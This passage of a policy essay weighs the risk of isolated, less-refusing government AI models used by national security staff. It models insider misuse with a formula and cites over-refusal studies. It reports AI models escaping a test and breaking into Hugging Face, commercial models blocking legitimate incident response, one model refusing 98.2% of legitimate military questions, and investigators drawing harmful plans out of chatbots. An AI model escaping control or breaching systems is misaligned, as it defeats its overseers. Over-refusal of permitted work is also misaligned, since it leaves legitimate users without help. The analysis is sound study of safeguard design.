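The most useful alternative would probably be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, where nobody in a security office would see the questions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that releasing a model this way removes most of the controls a developer would otherwise apply, such as identity checks and filters on questions and answers. Cory Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes planning software for military commands. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use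 It* (2026), he concedes that an insider would turn to such a model, run privately and with its safeguards disabled.

Suppose public and open-weight models would help 45 of every 100 malicious insiders, and a permissive government model would help the same 45 and five more. Only five of the 50 cases would then be attributable to the government model. Strict refusals at work would mostly lead people to ask the same question at home, where no agency keeps a log.

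This argument is strong when the insider wants general knowledge, but it depends on the government model having no real advantage over other models. One possible advantage is that it refuses less. Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses less when handling classified information, and someone at the department apparently wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. Open-weight models can also be permissive, so a lower refusal rate matters most if those models are less capable than the government's.

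The public currently seems to have more capable models than national security staff do, so for now an insider may get better general help from a phone. In his June White House memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to buy advanced models quickly, "closing the capability gap", and called for the most advanced models to be broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Some government teams can already apply for specialised biology and hacking models that the public can't use. If the policy succeeds, this part of the marginal-risk argument will get weaker.

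For an insider, the government model's clearest advantage over a public chatbot is its access to secrets. No public chatbot has access to information such as which part of a military base's power supply has no spare, or what a classified assessment concluded about a foreign weapon. To get the same help at home, an insider would first have to smuggle out the documents, which is much riskier than remembering a conclusion from the government model.

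Agencies can reasonably worry less about textbook chemistry on an isolated network, because a model adds little risk when the same information is already public. This argument gives little support for relaxing safeguards on classified weapons research, or on any ability that the agency's model has and public models lack.

### A rough calculation

The argument for substitution assumes that isolation reduces risk by more than weaker refusals increase it. A simple formula can test this. Let *N* be the number of malicious users, *p* the chance that one of them gets the model to help, and *q* the chance that this person then acts on the help. The risk is

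*R* = *N* × *p* × *q*

which is the expected number of insiders who get help and act on it.

Suppose an agency has 20 malicious users. On an ordinary network with strict refusals, each has a 5 per cent chance of getting help from the model and then a 10 per cent chance of acting on it, so the expected number of incidents is 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1. The agency then isolates the model, which halves the chance of acting to 5 per cent. Because the network is closed, it also relaxes the refusals, which raises the chance of getting help to 50 per cent. The expected number of incidents is now 20 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.5, five times as high.

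These numbers are invented, but a tenfold rise in elicitation is not absurd. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) altered a military model to refuse less. The share of difficult but legitimate questions it answered rose from 3 to 69.5 per cent, a factor of 23. Malicious requests might not follow the same pattern, so this is only a rough guide.

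The result depends on how much each factor changes:

| Chance of getting help | Chance of acting on it | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 50% | Halved | Five times as high |
| From 5% to 50% | Cut to a tenth | No change |
| From 5% to 50% | Cut to a twentieth | Halved |
| From 5% to 10% | Halved | No change |
| From 5% to 8% | Halved | Down by 20% |
| From 40% to 50% | Halved | Down by about 38% |

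If weaker refusals make elicitation ten times as likely, isolation has to make action less than a tenth as likely before the overall risk falls. A reduction that large is plausible for stealing a model's weights, but much less so for advice that somebody can remember. If isolation doesn't affect the chance of acting on such advice, the risk rises tenfold.

Isolation looks like a better substitute for strict refusals if those refusals were never very effective, as in the last row. GAO's investigators got harmful plans from all four chatbots they tested. If each test had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only about once in 160,000 times. Five per cent is therefore probably far too low for someone as persistent as the investigators, though it might be reasonable for someone who gives up after the first refusal.

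Most organisations would have both kinds of insider. Suppose that two of the 20 malicious users are persistent enough to succeed 90 per cent of the time with or without refusals, and that removing refusals raises the other 18 users' chance of success from 5 to 50 per cent. Even if isolation halves everyone's chance of acting, the total risk doubles. The two persistent users may also be more likely to carry out an attack, in which case refusals would matter less than this example suggests.

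The number of users can also reverse the result. If malicious people are spread evenly through the staff, giving the permissive model to only a fifth of the staff would return the risk in the first row to its original level.

Public chatbots stay open when an agency installs its own model, so the people who might misuse them are still there. Defenders of isolation might argue that this understates its benefit, because a public chatbot has vastly more users and so vastly more malicious ones. That would be a good point only if the government's model replaced the public one.

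The agency also doesn't have to give up refusals in order to isolate a model. With the same invented numbers, it has four choices:

| | Strict refusals | Weak refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Isolated network | 0.05 | 0.5 |

If an agency has already isolated its model, relaxing the refusals brings no further benefit from isolation. The formula's result rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, and no value of *q* reverses this because *q* is the same in both cases. The formula leaves out how serious each attack is and how much refusals harm honest users. The case for weaker refusals on an isolated network therefore has to depend mostly on the harm to honest users.

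### When safeguards are too tight

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in that turned out to be the work of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Ondrejka reports that the company's security team first tried to investigate with commercial AI services. This required submitting the intruder's commands and attack code, which the services' safety controls blocked because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran itself, and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

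Ondrejka concludes that the rules restrict defenders while attackers use whatever works. He discloses that his company has a commercial interest in easier access. Hugging Face's experience shows that competent people with a legitimate and urgent task will abandon a model that keeps refusing. Because Hugging Face is a private company, its experience doesn't show how often government staff turn to unapproved tools, but a soldier who used one on a personal phone could expose the details of an operation.

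A model can also refuse a request during combat. Michael told Fortune (2026) he had worried about what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight" and left American personnel at risk.

Estimates of how often models refuse legitimate military questions vary widely. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models. In their main test, they gave 31 public models 221 realistic questions written by Army veterans. One model refused 98.2 per cent of the questions, and the best answered only two-thirds. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another test of models on military questions, the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent.

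The difference is probably due mainly to the choice of questions. The veterans deliberately wrote questions that models were likely to refuse, so their results are a poor estimate of how often models refuse in ordinary use. But a low average refusal rate can also mislead. In *ARMOR 2025*, the few refusals tended to involve serious matters, such as when troops may use force and how they should treat detainees. A model may therefore rarely refuse and still be unhelpful when a soldier most needs it.

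FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a military model should never refuse a legitimate question. They would remove only the safety behaviours that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission, keep many others, and protect the resulting models with strong security. Loosening a finished model also made it less accurate, so honest users would get more answers, but more of those answers would be wrong. One version that answered 69.5 per cent of the questions did 2 per cent worse on other military tasks on average, and another that answered 93 per cent did about 14 per cent worse.

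To find both kinds of error, an agency can have staff report requests that the model wrongly refused, and have testers pose as malicious insiders with real jobs to see what the model gives them. An agency that collects only the staff reports will tend to loosen its safeguards too far, because malicious users who get answers have no reason to report them.
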